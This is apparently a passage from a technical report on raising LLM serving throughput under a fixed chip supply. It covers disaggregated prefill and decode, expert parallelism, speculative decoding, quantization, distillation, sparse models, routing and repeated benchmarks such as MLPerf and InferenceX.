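In *Beyond the Buzz*, Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025) simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, excluding any that took more than 10 seconds to produce a first token. Running prefill and decode on separate chips helped most with models above about 10 billion parameters and inputs much longer than outputs. Chunked prefill on shared chips worked best with long outputs and relaxed latency targets. A country that accepted slower answers to save chips would therefore gain less from separation than a service competing on speed.

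*When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) quantifies this, again in simulation, for a different type of accelerator called an NPU. When inputs were no longer than outputs, separation reduced every model's throughput to at most 0.89× that of shared chips. With input-heavy traffic, seven of eight models gained, while DeepSeek V4 Pro still lost 5%. A design that also runs attention on its own chips gained 1.05 to 1.92×. Its average gain fell to 1.27× at 1,000 input tokens per output token, because the decode chips were increasingly idle.

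Good prefix caching may reduce what coding agents gain from separation. These agents appear to suit separation, with over 200 input tokens per output token in the AgentX medians. But when 95% of input tokens are reused from the cache, the chips process only about 11 new input tokens per output token.

Results on real hardware are mixed too. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's strongest rack-scale setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro used separate pools. On AMD's MI355X, separate pools did slightly better at high throughput and worse at low latency.

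The pools also have to be the right size. In the simulations by Mitra and colleagues, 3.5 prefill chips per decode chip worked well with relaxed latency targets and poorly with strict ones, and a ratio of 0.5 did the reverse. If traffic changes and the operator can't reassign chips quickly, one pool sits idle.

Shared chips can sometimes gain more from a change in scheduling. In SGLang, a stream of new inputs had been holding up answers on other chips. When engineers made it run decode steps between inputs, output throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose 141%, but the median wait for the first token went from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Quilici and colleagues put the limit for an online service at about 5 to 10 seconds, so this gain is available only for work that can tolerate long waits.

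### Spreading experts over many chips

Operators can divide a mixture-of-experts model across chips in two main ways. Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every expert. Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts selected for it.

Spreading the experts over more chips leaves more memory for KV caches. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, take up about 42 of the 80 gigabytes on each H100 when 16 chips share them, but about 9 when 72 do, ignoring the parts that operators copy onto several chips. The extra memory allows larger batches. Each expert also receives tokens from many more users, so a chip processes more tokens each time it reads the expert's weights.

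LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) compared this design with tensor parallelism across groups of 16 chips, using DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. The design raised prefill throughput by up to 3.3× and decode throughput by 5.2×, to 22,282 tokens per second per eight-chip server with 2,000-token inputs. LMSYS attributes the decode gain largely to batches four times as large.

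The 5.2× gain doesn't isolate the effect of expert parallelism, because the new system also separated prefill from decode and used faster programs for matrix arithmetic. Users waited 2 to 5 seconds for the first token and then got about 10 tokens per second, less than a third of the 35 that Epoch AI assumes people expect. LMSYS gives no latency for the baseline, so slower service may account for part of the gain.

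Some experts are used much more often than others, and every chip has to wait for the busiest chip. Copying the heavily used experts and spreading them more evenly across chips raised decode throughput 2.54× in the same experiments. The test traffic matched the statistics the software had used to plan the layout. Real traffic changes, so an operator would probably gain less.

Expert parallelism needs heavy traffic to perform well. *Moebius* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on eight H200s and found tensor parallelism faster with small batches and expert parallelism faster with large ones. *MoE-Inference-Bench* (2025) found tensor parallelism better on H100s, because fast links within a server let the GPUs combine the slices quickly. At larger scale, vLLM reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200 with DeepSeek models by spreading the experts across many GPUs.

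A country with a capped supply of chips could get this gain only where it had dozens of chips on a fast network and enough users for one large model. The same number of chips spread across universities and small companies would produce fewer tokens.

### Speculative decoding

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, introduced a way to get several tokens from one reading of a large model's weights:

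1. A small draft model produces the next few tokens, for example three, one after another.
2. The large model processes all three in a single pass and computes its own probabilities for each position.
3. The software compares the two models' probabilities and accepts or rejects each drafted token in order.
4. At the first rejection, it picks a replacement and discards the remaining drafts. If it accepts all three, the same pass supplies a fourth token.

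Each pass of the large model therefore yields between one and four tokens.

The acceptance rule keeps the draft model from changing the probabilities of the output text. If the large model gives a drafted token probability *p* and the draft model gives it *q*, the software always accepts the token when *q* is no larger than *p*, and otherwise accepts it with probability *p* ÷ *q*. After a rejection, it draws the replacement only from tokens for which *p* is larger than *q*, in proportion to *p* − *q*.

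For example, suppose only two tokens are possible. The large model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50% each, and the draft model gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%.

- The draft model proposes "cat" 70% of the time. The software accepts five-sevenths of these proposals, so "cat" comes out 50% of the time.
- It rejects the other 20%. Only "dog" was underrated, so "dog" replaces "cat" in all of these cases.
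- The draft model proposes "dog" 30% of the time, and the software always accepts. With the replacements, "dog" also reaches 50%.

The same reasoning works for any number of tokens. A token comes out as an accepted draft with probability equal to the smaller of *p* and *q*. If *p* is larger, replacements add the missing *p* − *q*, so the total is *p* either way. A bad draft model makes the process slower but doesn't change the probabilities.

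*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) confirmed this with statistical tests and got identical text when the model always chose its most likely token. Liu and colleagues did see small differences in output length on vLLM, but they saw similar ones without speculative decoding when they changed the batch size, which suggests that rounding caused them.

The speedup depends on the acceptance rate, which is 80% in the example (50% for "cat" plus 30% for "dog"). If every draft has an 80% chance of acceptance and the software drafts three tokens at a time, then:

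**expected tokens per pass = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95**

If drafting takes no time and checking four positions takes no longer than producing one token, decode runs 2.95× faster. If each draft step takes 5% as long as a step of the large model, the gain is 2.57× (2.95 ÷ 1.15). The large model does more arithmetic in total because it computes four positions to get 2.95 tokens, or 1.36 positions per token.

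The 2.95× figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 3× for decode at a fixed batch size. That estimate falls to 1.6 to 2× when prefill is included.

### Why large batches reduce the gain

Speculative decoding adds little time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory. Large batches use the same units, which leaves less idle capacity for speculative decoding. A B200 can process about 280 tokens per pass before arithmetic becomes the limit, according to the simple formula for a dense model with short inputs. With three drafted tokens, each user takes up four positions, so about 70 users reach that limit.

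The table uses the 80% acceptance rate and leaves out the time spent drafting. Output is in tokens per unit of time, where one unit is the time the chip takes to read the weights once.

| Users | Speculative decoding | Output per user | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Off | 1 | 70 |
| 70 | On | 2.95 | 207 |
| 280 | Off | 1 | 280 |
| 280 | On | 0.74 | 207 |

Speculative decoding nearly triples output with 70 users. With 280 users, it cuts output by about a quarter, because each pass takes four times as long and some of the work goes into rejected drafts. Total output is highest with the large batch and no speculative decoding. Speculative decoding is therefore of little use to an operator with many users who can wait, but it helps a lot when an operator must answer a few users quickly.

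Measurements show the same decline. All the rows below use versions of EAGLE, which adds a small drafting component to the large model.

| Source | Model and task | Speedup, small batch | Speedup, larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, school math | 1.73× at batch size 1 | 1.21× at 128 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B on four H100s, chat | 1.96× at 1 | 1.72× at 32 |
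| Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec* | Qwen3-8B, coding agent | Over 2.5× at 1 | Below 1× above 32 |

Drafting more tokens makes the speedup decline faster as batches grow. Liu and colleagues also tried checking 21 drafted tokens at once, arranged as a tree of alternative continuations. This helped slightly at a batch size of one, but by 64 it was slower than plain decoding on every task, while a chain of three drafted tokens was still faster. *JS²* (2026) found that at high enough loads, even a single drafted token slowed serving, and that this happened at smaller batches on a consumer RTX 4090 than on an A100.

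Wang and colleagues report that the gain ends near 32 users, while Liu and colleagues still saw a gain at 128. Different chips, tasks and settings probably explain some of this difference. Wang and colleagues were also promoting a rival drafting method, which reached at most 2.02×, so they had less reason to tune EAGLE well.

Careful engineering can keep speculative decoding useful at larger batch sizes. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports speedups of 1.4 to 2.0× at large batch sizes in Meta's production system on H100s. It also cites an earlier vLLM test in which EAGLE's speedup fell from 1.3× to 0.7× as the batch size grew from 2 to 48. Meta's software drafts fewer tokens when batches are large, and its engineers removed many delays between the GPUs and the CPUs that control them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the speedup was greater at large batch sizes than at small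 ones.

Long contexts are the main reason the two methods are only partly substitutes. When contexts are long, the chips can spend most of decode reading KV caches even with large batches, which leaves arithmetic units free to check drafts.

Prefix caching can make speculative decoding more useful by reducing the arithmetic needed for prefill. For a thousand users with 8,000 tokens of input each on one rack, adding speculative decoding to chunked prefill shortens the batch only from 1.4 to 1.3 seconds, because 1.3 seconds of arithmetic remain, 1.0 of them for prefill. If 95% of every input is cached, the arithmetic drops to roughly 0.35 seconds, and speculative decoding could then shorten the batch to about 0.47 seconds, a gain of 3×. The calculation assumes ideal overlap, and the coding agent that Wang and colleagues tested lost speed in large batches. Still, it shows why a multiplier measured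 on one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another.

Drafting also takes up memory. Pairing Qwen3-8B with a separate 0.6-billion-parameter draft model raised the cache from 144 to 256 KiB per token, which would leave room for far fewer requests on the chip. EAGLE increased the cache by only about 3%. Some newer methods need whole chips for drafting. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports speeds about 30% above the strongest earlier methods, but runs the draft model on additional GPUs. With a fixed stock of accelerators, those GPUs would have to come from other work.

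### What operators already use

Most of these methods were in production well before 2026. By September 2025, Meta was serving Llama models with separate prefill and decode, paged memory, saved prefixes and speculative decoding. DeepSeek was already spreading experts over many chips, and the LMSYS experiment was an attempt to reproduce its system with open software. Epoch AI thinks most major providers probably use speculative decoding.

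| Method | Status by 2026 | Who could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching and paged memory | Default in vLLM | Operators of very old or improvised servers |
| Prefix caching | Standard, but often poorly tuned | Services for coding agents, especially with too little ordinary memory |
| Separate prefill and decode | Common at large providers | Large services with long, mostly new inputs |
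| Wide expert parallelism | In use at large providers, difficult to run well | Operators that can pool chips and traffic |
| Speculative decoding | Probably standard at major providers | Services with small batches or long contexts |

If large AI companies own most of a country's chips, its current output therefore already includes the big efficiency gains, but smaller ones continue. SGLang's output on AgentX rose by 26.75% after it stopped compiling a new program for nearly every input length. In Nvidia's routing software, a faster way of tracking expired cache entries raised throughput by 13.7%. Engineers measured these gains on different systems, so their combined effect is not simply their product.

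Production services can also have much lower throughput than tests that use the same software. DeepSeek's production service processed about 32,200 new input tokens per second on each eight-chip server, roughly half the 62,700 in the company's published test.

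## Experiments on quantized, distilled and smaller models

Operators can also serve more requests by switching to a model that uses less accelerator time per request, as long as it still performs the task well enough. They can quantize the original model, distill it into a smaller one, choose a sparser design, or send easy requests to a small model.

### Rounding to fewer bits

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces each number with the nearest value on a coarser scale. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. In the simple scheme that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, software spaces these values evenly across each group of numbers:

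**step size = (largest number − smallest number) ÷ (number of values − 1)**

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.6 to 0.9, and one of them is 0.234.

- With 8 bits, the step is 1.5 ÷ 255, or about 0.006, and 0.234 becomes 0.235.
- With 4 bits, the step is 1.5 ÷ 15, or 0.1, and 0.234 becomes 0.2.

One unusually large weight can make rounding much coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 8.4 instead of 0.9, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.6, and every weight between −0.3 and 0.3 would be rounded to zero. With 8 bits, the step would still be only 0.035.

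*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, describes these outliers as the main obstacle to 4-bit models. One remedy is to use small groups, so that each outlier reduces the precision of fewer other numbers. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has one scale for every 16 numbers, and the open format MXFP4 has one for every 32. Counting the scales, a "4-bit" number takes up 4.5 bits in NVFP4 and 4.25 bits in MXFP4.

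Another remedy is to transform the numbers before rounding so that each outlier is spread over its neighbors, then undo the transformation afterward. Jokar compares published results for Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations. The original model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 5.5. Perplexity rose to 83 with a method that only rescaled the numbers, but to only about 6 with several stronger transformations.

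### Weights, activations and cache

Operators can quantize three kinds of numbers, and each saves something different.

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces memory traffic, because the chip reads about a quarter as many bytes for each decode step. But if only the weights are quantized, the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the arithmetic takes as long as before. A smaller KV cache also reduces memory traffic, especially with long contexts, and leaves room for more users.

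Quantization speeds up arithmetic only if it covers activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token, as well as weights. A chip's fast low-precision circuits need both numbers in a multiplication to be in a low-precision format. Prefill and large batches benefit most, because arithmetic limits their speed.

The savings also depend on the chip. According to Jokar, Nvidia's A100 could multiply 4-bit integers at four times its 16-bit speed. The H100 dropped this feature and added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and AMD's MI355X multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly. A country with only H100s could speed up its arithmetic by using 8-bit numbers, but going to 4 bits would only save memory. Converting numbers back to higher precision also takes time. Jokar cites a test of the serving system QServe in which this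 overhead was 20 to 90% on older chips.

### Throughput at 8 and 4 bits

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection reports serving Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, at three precisions on Nvidia B300 chips. The 8-bit version quantizes most of the large matrices and the KV cache. The 4-bit version quantizes only the experts, which hold most of the weights. The table gives output tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second.

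| Version | Chips per copy of the model | 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | Recorded coding sessions (AgentX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 | 211 | 122 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 325 | 182 |
| 4-bit | 8 | 882 | at least 296 |
| 8-bit | 4 | 331 | 204 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 1,263 | at least 457 |

On eight chips with the shorter inputs, the 4-bit version produced 4.2× as many tokens as the 16-bit one. On four chips, it produced 6.0× as many per chip. The 16-bit version barely fits on four chips, where its weights leave room for only 213,000 tokens of cache, compared with 8.2 million for the 4-bit version.

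These gains are large partly because Reflection compared the versions at a fixed speed of 50 tokens per second per user, and a faster version can run larger batches before it slows to that speed. With only eight users on eight chips, the 4-bit version was 1.6× as fast as the 16-bit one (199 tokens per second per user, against 126).

Two other tests fit this explanation. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a gain of 1.58× from NVFP4 for the small model Qwen3-8B, with eight requests at a time on a gaming GPU. *ReQAT* (2026) reports a gain of up to 3.13× on a B200 with batches of up to 256 requests. Part of that gain came from saving memory, since the 16-bit version couldn't sustain such large batches when answers were long.

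An operator who already uses 8 bits would gain less. In Reflection's tests with the shorter inputs, going from 8 to 4 bits raised throughput 2.7× on eight chips and 3.8× on four. Those figures are probably too high for most operators, because the 8-bit version seems poorly tuned. With eight users, it was hardly faster than the 16-bit version (128 tokens per second against 126), even though the chips had to read about half as many bytes of weights.

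### What the models lose

Quantization had little effect on Beam's benchmark scores. Across 22 benchmarks, the 8-bit version averaged 0.03 points higher than the original, which is noise. The 4-bit version averaged less than half a point below the original and scored lower on 16 of the 22. Since repeated runs of the same model can differ by a point or two on some of these tests, Reflection also compared the models token by token. The 4-bit version's most likely next token matched the original's 96.8% of the time.

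Smaller models lose more accuracy when quantized. Verma tested Llama 3.1 8B in NVFP4 and found that it lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 3.8 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of size with four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its larger model, R1. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, across five tests of math, science and programming.

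| Parameters | Everything at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 3 bits | Everything at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −0.4 | −1.4 | −16.6 | −10.3 |
| 7 billion | +0.9 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −10.4 |
| 14 billion | −1.3 | −1.9 | −5.3 | −4.5 |
| 32 billion | +0.1 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

"Everything" means weights, activations and KV cache. The last column shows results from the best of the methods Liu and colleagues tried. With plain rounding to MXFP4, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 12.2 points instead of 2.3.

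The losses were also larger on harder math, which the averages don't show. With everything at 4 bits, the largest model lost 4.2 points on competition math, 1.4 on a mixed set of math problems, and nothing on GSM8K. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in newer Qwen3 models, whose scores hardly changed on general tests but fell on hard math. *CodeQuant2* (2026) also reports large drops on competition math when existing methods quantize both weights and activations to 4 bits. An operator who tested a 4-bit model only on easy questions could miss these losses.

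Quantization can also hurt performance on long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models with up to 128,000 tokens of input. On average, 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than a point, and the three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The losses grew with the length of the input and were up to five times as large in languages other than English. The largest loss was 59 points, for Llama 3.1 70B on a multilingual search task with a 4-bit method that Mekala and colleagues describe as the default in popular software. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same method on the same task.

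Beam's 4-bit version seems to have avoided this problem. Both it and the original scored between 78 and 79% on a test of reasoning across long documents. Reflection chose the rounding scales using 1,000 recorded agent sessions of 32,768 tokens each, and kept the attention layers at 16 bits. The calibration took about six hours on eight chips, so a country's operators could use the same method with little compute.

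Quantization can also make a model write longer answers, so it completes fewer tasks per token. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that mild quantization left the length of reasoning almost unchanged. But in one 3-bit test, accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and the average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. That model would have to produce about eight times as many tokens per second to solve problems at the same rate as before, but reading 3-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones could make it at most 5.3× as fast.

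Developers can recover much of the accuracy lost to quantization with extra training. In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights as it learns, so it adapts to them. In quantization-aware distillation, a rounded copy of the model learns to match the original's outputs. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that distillation restored several of Nvidia's models to nearly their 16-bit accuracy, using modest computation compared to the original post-training.

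### What lower precision could still add

Several major open models already come with 4-bit weights. Jokar lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the model for 4-bit expert weights and using them directly in inference. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. An operator who runs these models as released already gets most of the savings in memory traffic.

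Epoch AI's ceiling of 640,000 tokens per second for a rack running Kimi K2.6 also assumes 4-bit weights and the chips' 4-bit arithmetic speed, so multiplying it by Reflection's 4.2× would count the same gain twice. An operator may need more quantization to reach the ceiling. According to the card for *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, an unofficial version, Moonshot's official release combines 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, so its arithmetic would run well below 4-bit speed. The unofficial version also reduces the activations to 4 bits and loses 0.57 points on MMLU. That is encouraging, but general tests like MMLU tend to miss damage from quantization.

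The KV cache has more room for compression. Liu and colleagues found that a 4-bit cache lowered the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models by less than 0.1 points. Jokar describes a method that stores the cache in about 2.3 bits. With it, models with 32 billion parameters or more scored about the same as the originals, but a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model lost 3.8 points.

Coding agents would benefit most from a 4-bit cache. With 200 sessions of 88,000 tokens each, a rack running Kimi K2.6 would read about 580 gigabytes of 8-bit cache and 500 gigabytes of weights at each token step. A 4-bit cache would cut the total from 1,080 to 790 gigabytes, raising throughput about 1.4× if memory traffic is the limit. But Kimi's attention design already compresses the cache, so the model may tolerate rounding less well than the models in these tests.

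Weights below 4 bits look much less promising. Going from 4 bits to 3 would cut weight traffic by at most a quarter, and none of the chips that Jokar covers can multiply 3-bit numbers directly. Even the 32-billion-parameter model lost 3.2 points at 3 bits. Quantization is therefore a one-off gain, still large for anyone serving 16-bit models but probably well under 2× for a provider that already uses 4-bit weights and activations.

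### Training a small model on a large one

In the standard distillation procedure, which *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) describes for quantized models, the small "student" and the large "teacher" process the same text:

1. For each position, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token.
2. The student does the same.
3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

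The student learns more from the probabilities than from the correct token alone. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6% as Australia's capital, the student also learns which mistake is plausible. In a simpler version, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek used this method with about 800,000 selected samples from R1.

Liu and colleagues measured the distilled models' scores at 16-bit precision. The smaller models lost more performance on some tasks than on others.

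| Test | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 91.4% | 94.4% |
| Competition math (AIME) | 45.0% | 61.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.5% | 54.9% |

The smaller student needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token. It scores only three points lower on grade-school math but solves a third fewer programming problems. If both models wrote answers of the same length, the smaller one would solve about three times as many programming problems with the same arithmetic. This helps an operator who has a long queue of varied problems and a way to check the answers, but not a user whose problem only the larger model can solve.

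Quantizing a large model can work better than switching to a small one. Liu and colleagues compared models that take up about 14.5 gigabytes, and found that two 32-billion-parameter models with 3-bit weights beat a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights by around 17 points on programming. The large models still do over four times as much arithmetic per token, so this advantage matters mainly where memory is the limit.

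Quantization and distillation can also interact. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 lost 10 points on competition math when its weights were quantized to 3 bits. QwQ-32B, which is the same size but was trained with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), lost 15 points.

### How fast the necessary size has fallen

New small models can often match older large ones. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this trend with 29 open models released since 2023. They first trained a series of small reference models and used it to estimate how scores on five benchmarks rise with size. For any other model, they could then calculate its effective size, meaning the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score:

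**density = effective size ÷ actual size**

A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score would shrink roughly 12-fold per year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B, from September 2023, with 35% as many parameters.

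If that rate continued, it would far exceed any gain from quantization. But it describes the best new model at each date, on benchmarks that developers also watch. Distillation doesn't seem to explain the trend. Xiao and colleagues compared some distilled and pruned models (pruning removes parameters) with their originals and found that the smaller versions usually had lower density. A student with a quarter of its teacher's parameters would therefore usually have less than a quarter of the teacher's effective size. Their comparison predates the R1 students, which may have done better.

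*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found slower progress. It estimated that algorithms became about 3× more efficient per year, after adjusting benchmark costs for cheaper hardware and competition. Its method counts all the tokens a model uses to finish a benchmark, while density counts only parameters. A small model that matches a large one by writing a much longer answer would therefore look more efficient when measured by density. The 3× figure is safer for estimating how many tasks a fixed stock of chips can complete.

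The main objection is that small models can't hold as much factual knowledge as large ones, and benchmark scores leave this out. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, agrees that reasoning skills fit into ever fewer parameters but argues that facts do not. A model can't work out the year an obscure university opened, so it has to store it. Earlier experiments estimated that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

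To test the argument, Li wrote a benchmark of 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. If factual knowledge followed the Densing Law, the accuracy of models of a given size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is strong evidence against applying the Densing Law to every kind of request. A small model could look facts up in a database or on the web, but the retrieved text adds input tokens that the chips must process.

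Small models may also look better on public benchmarks than in use. Epoch AI found that a model small enough for one high-end gaming GPU can match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for specific benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar problem when it compared open models of any size with the best closed ones. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

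A capped country could keep collecting this gain only if someone went on training better small models, or if it could import them.

### Sparse designs

Some mixture-of-experts models are now very sparse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters but activates 104 billion per token, using 16 of its 896 experts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash activates 16 billion of its 748 billion parameters during decode. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists scores for both models.

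| Test | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 90.6 | 88.3 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 54.8 | 46.7 |
| Reasoning across long documents (AA-LCR) | 84.0 | 88.7 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 39.1 | 46.9 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 14.3 | 23.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 44.5 | 53.7 |

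DeepSeek's model does better on practical work with 6.5 times fewer active parameters, but clearly worse on knowledge and difficult science. Li's results may explain this difference, because among mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted factual knowledge better than the number of parameters active per token. A sparse model can therefore do less arithmetic without losing many facts, as long as its total size stays large.

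That size limits the savings, because a large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the chips still have to read almost all the weights. Measured by weights read, DeepSeek's model has an advantage of at most 3.7× over Kimi K3 if both use the same number of bits per weight. All the weights also have to fit in memory. At 4.25 bits each, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would fill 19 H100s before counting any user's cache. Small operators with old chips would struggle to run such a model.

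Gundlach and colleagues found that, on a test of graduate-level science, mixture-of-experts models offered most of the best combinations of price and accuracy at moderate and high cost. Dense models were better value at the lowest accuracy levels. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have had better training data, so their design probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

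### Sending easy requests to small models

An operator can use different models for different requests. A router is software that predicts which model can handle a request and sends it there. In an alternative called a cascade, a small model answers first, and the request goes to a large model only if the answer looks unreliable.

Suppose the small model needs a fifth as much chip time as the large one and can handle 60% of requests. A perfect router would use 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 of the original chip time, a gain of 1.9×. A cascade runs the small model on every request and the large one on the remaining 40%, so it would use 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, a gain of 1.7×. Both methods would reach their maximum gain of 5× if the small model could handle every request.

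In practice, the small model also keeps some requests that it gets wrong. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) measured how well a small model's mistakes can be predicted. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 100 grade-school math problems four times each, and its most common answer was right on 62 of them. A simple statistical model estimated how likely each of these answers was to be correct, mainly from how well the four attempts agreed. Of the 50 answers with the highest estimates, 47 were right.

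A cascade built on that signal would send half of the problems to a larger model and accept three wrong answers from the small one. If each small-model attempt took 5% as much chip time as a large-model answer, the four attempts per problem would take 20% and the forwarded half another 50%. The total would be 70% of the chip time needed to send every problem to the large model, a gain of 1.4×. The test covered only 100 problems of a single type, so it demonstrates the method but is weak evidence of the gain possible on a chatbot's mixed traffic.

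Kaliaperumal found much smaller savings when choosing among six leading models on 14 benchmarks. Picking the cheapest model within one point of the best on each benchmark cost 95% as much as always picking the best one. This router had the advantage of being given the scores in advance, but it chose one model for each whole benchmark, so it couldn't send easy and hard questions to different models. It also allowed a loss of only one point, and the best model often won by more.

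The case for small models is stronger for everyday work than for the hardest benchmarks. OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna outscored GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 benchmarks of agentic and professional work. It lost on most of the others and scored only 41.3% on a test of recall from long inputs, against 81.5% for GPT-5.5. A router that chose models only by how difficult a question seemed could send Luna a simple question about a very long contract and get a wrong answer, so it would also need to account for input length.

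A country's potential savings depend on how much of its workload a small model can handle, which none of these tests measured on live traffic. With a small model that needs a fifth as much chip time, perfect routing would let the same chips serve 1.5× as much work if 40% of the workload were easy enough for that model, and 2.8× as much if 80% were. These shares should be measured by chip time, since a few long coding sessions can use more of it than thousands of short questions.

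## Benchmarks repeated on the same hardware

Repeating a benchmark on the same chip approximates the situation of a country under a chip cap, which would keep its chips and change their software. If the model, the latency target and the chip stay the same, any rise in throughput must come from the software or its settings. Two public benchmarks, MLPerf Inference and InferenceX, have run long enough to allow such comparisons.

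### How MLPerf defines a result

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a round of MLPerf Inference results about every six months. Chip makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for peer review, which insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) lists among the suite's safeguards. In the main "closed" division, everyone has to use the same model and inputs. The DeepSeek-R1 test uses 4,388 problems. Submitters can quantize the model, but their system must keep 99% of the 16-bit model's accuracy.

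Each test has up to three scenarios. In the offline scenario, all requests are available at once and there is no latency limit. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random intervals and the system must meet latency limits. For one server test, the cloud company Lambda gives the limit as 80 milliseconds between tokens, or 12.5 tokens per second for each user, which is about a third of the speed Epoch AI assumes people expect. MLCommons (2026) added a stricter interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026. It requires tokens to arrive five times as fast as in the server scenario and cuts the maximum wait for the first token by a factor of 1.3.

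MLPerf's official metric is the throughput of the whole system. Analysts divide it by the number of chips to get throughput per chip, which depends heavily on the system. In the April 2026 round, Nvidia listed 8,064 tokens per second per chip for a GB300 rack on the DeepSeek-R1 server test. Four linked racks with the same chip produced 1,555,110 tokens per second on that test, or 5,400 per chip, so the single rack's throughput per chip was 1.5 times as high. Comparisons between rounds therefore need systems of the same size.

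### How InferenceX defines a result

Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, introduced SemiAnalysis's benchmark, since renamed InferenceX. SemiAnalysis runs each setup with 4, 8, 16 and more simultaneous requests and plots throughput per chip against the speed each user gets. It then keeps the points that no other setup beats on both measures. The benchmark sets no single latency limit, so analysts can read off throughput at whatever speed they think users need.

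In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A reported gain is therefore nearly meaningless without the per-user speed at which it was measured.

The original tests use three fixed combinations of input and output length: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, 1,024 in and 8,192 out, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out. The inputs are random tokens, so prefix caching can't help. A new request starts as soon as an earlier one finishes, which keeps the load constant. Chip makers supply the settings, and SemiAnalysis asks them to stay close to their public installation guides. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the firm ran the tests nightly at first but now repeats them only when a configuration changes, and it keeps the old results.

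### Six months on one rack

The largest well-documented MLPerf gain is for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia cites MLCommons entry numbers for both rounds, which used the same hardware. The figures are in tokens per second per chip.

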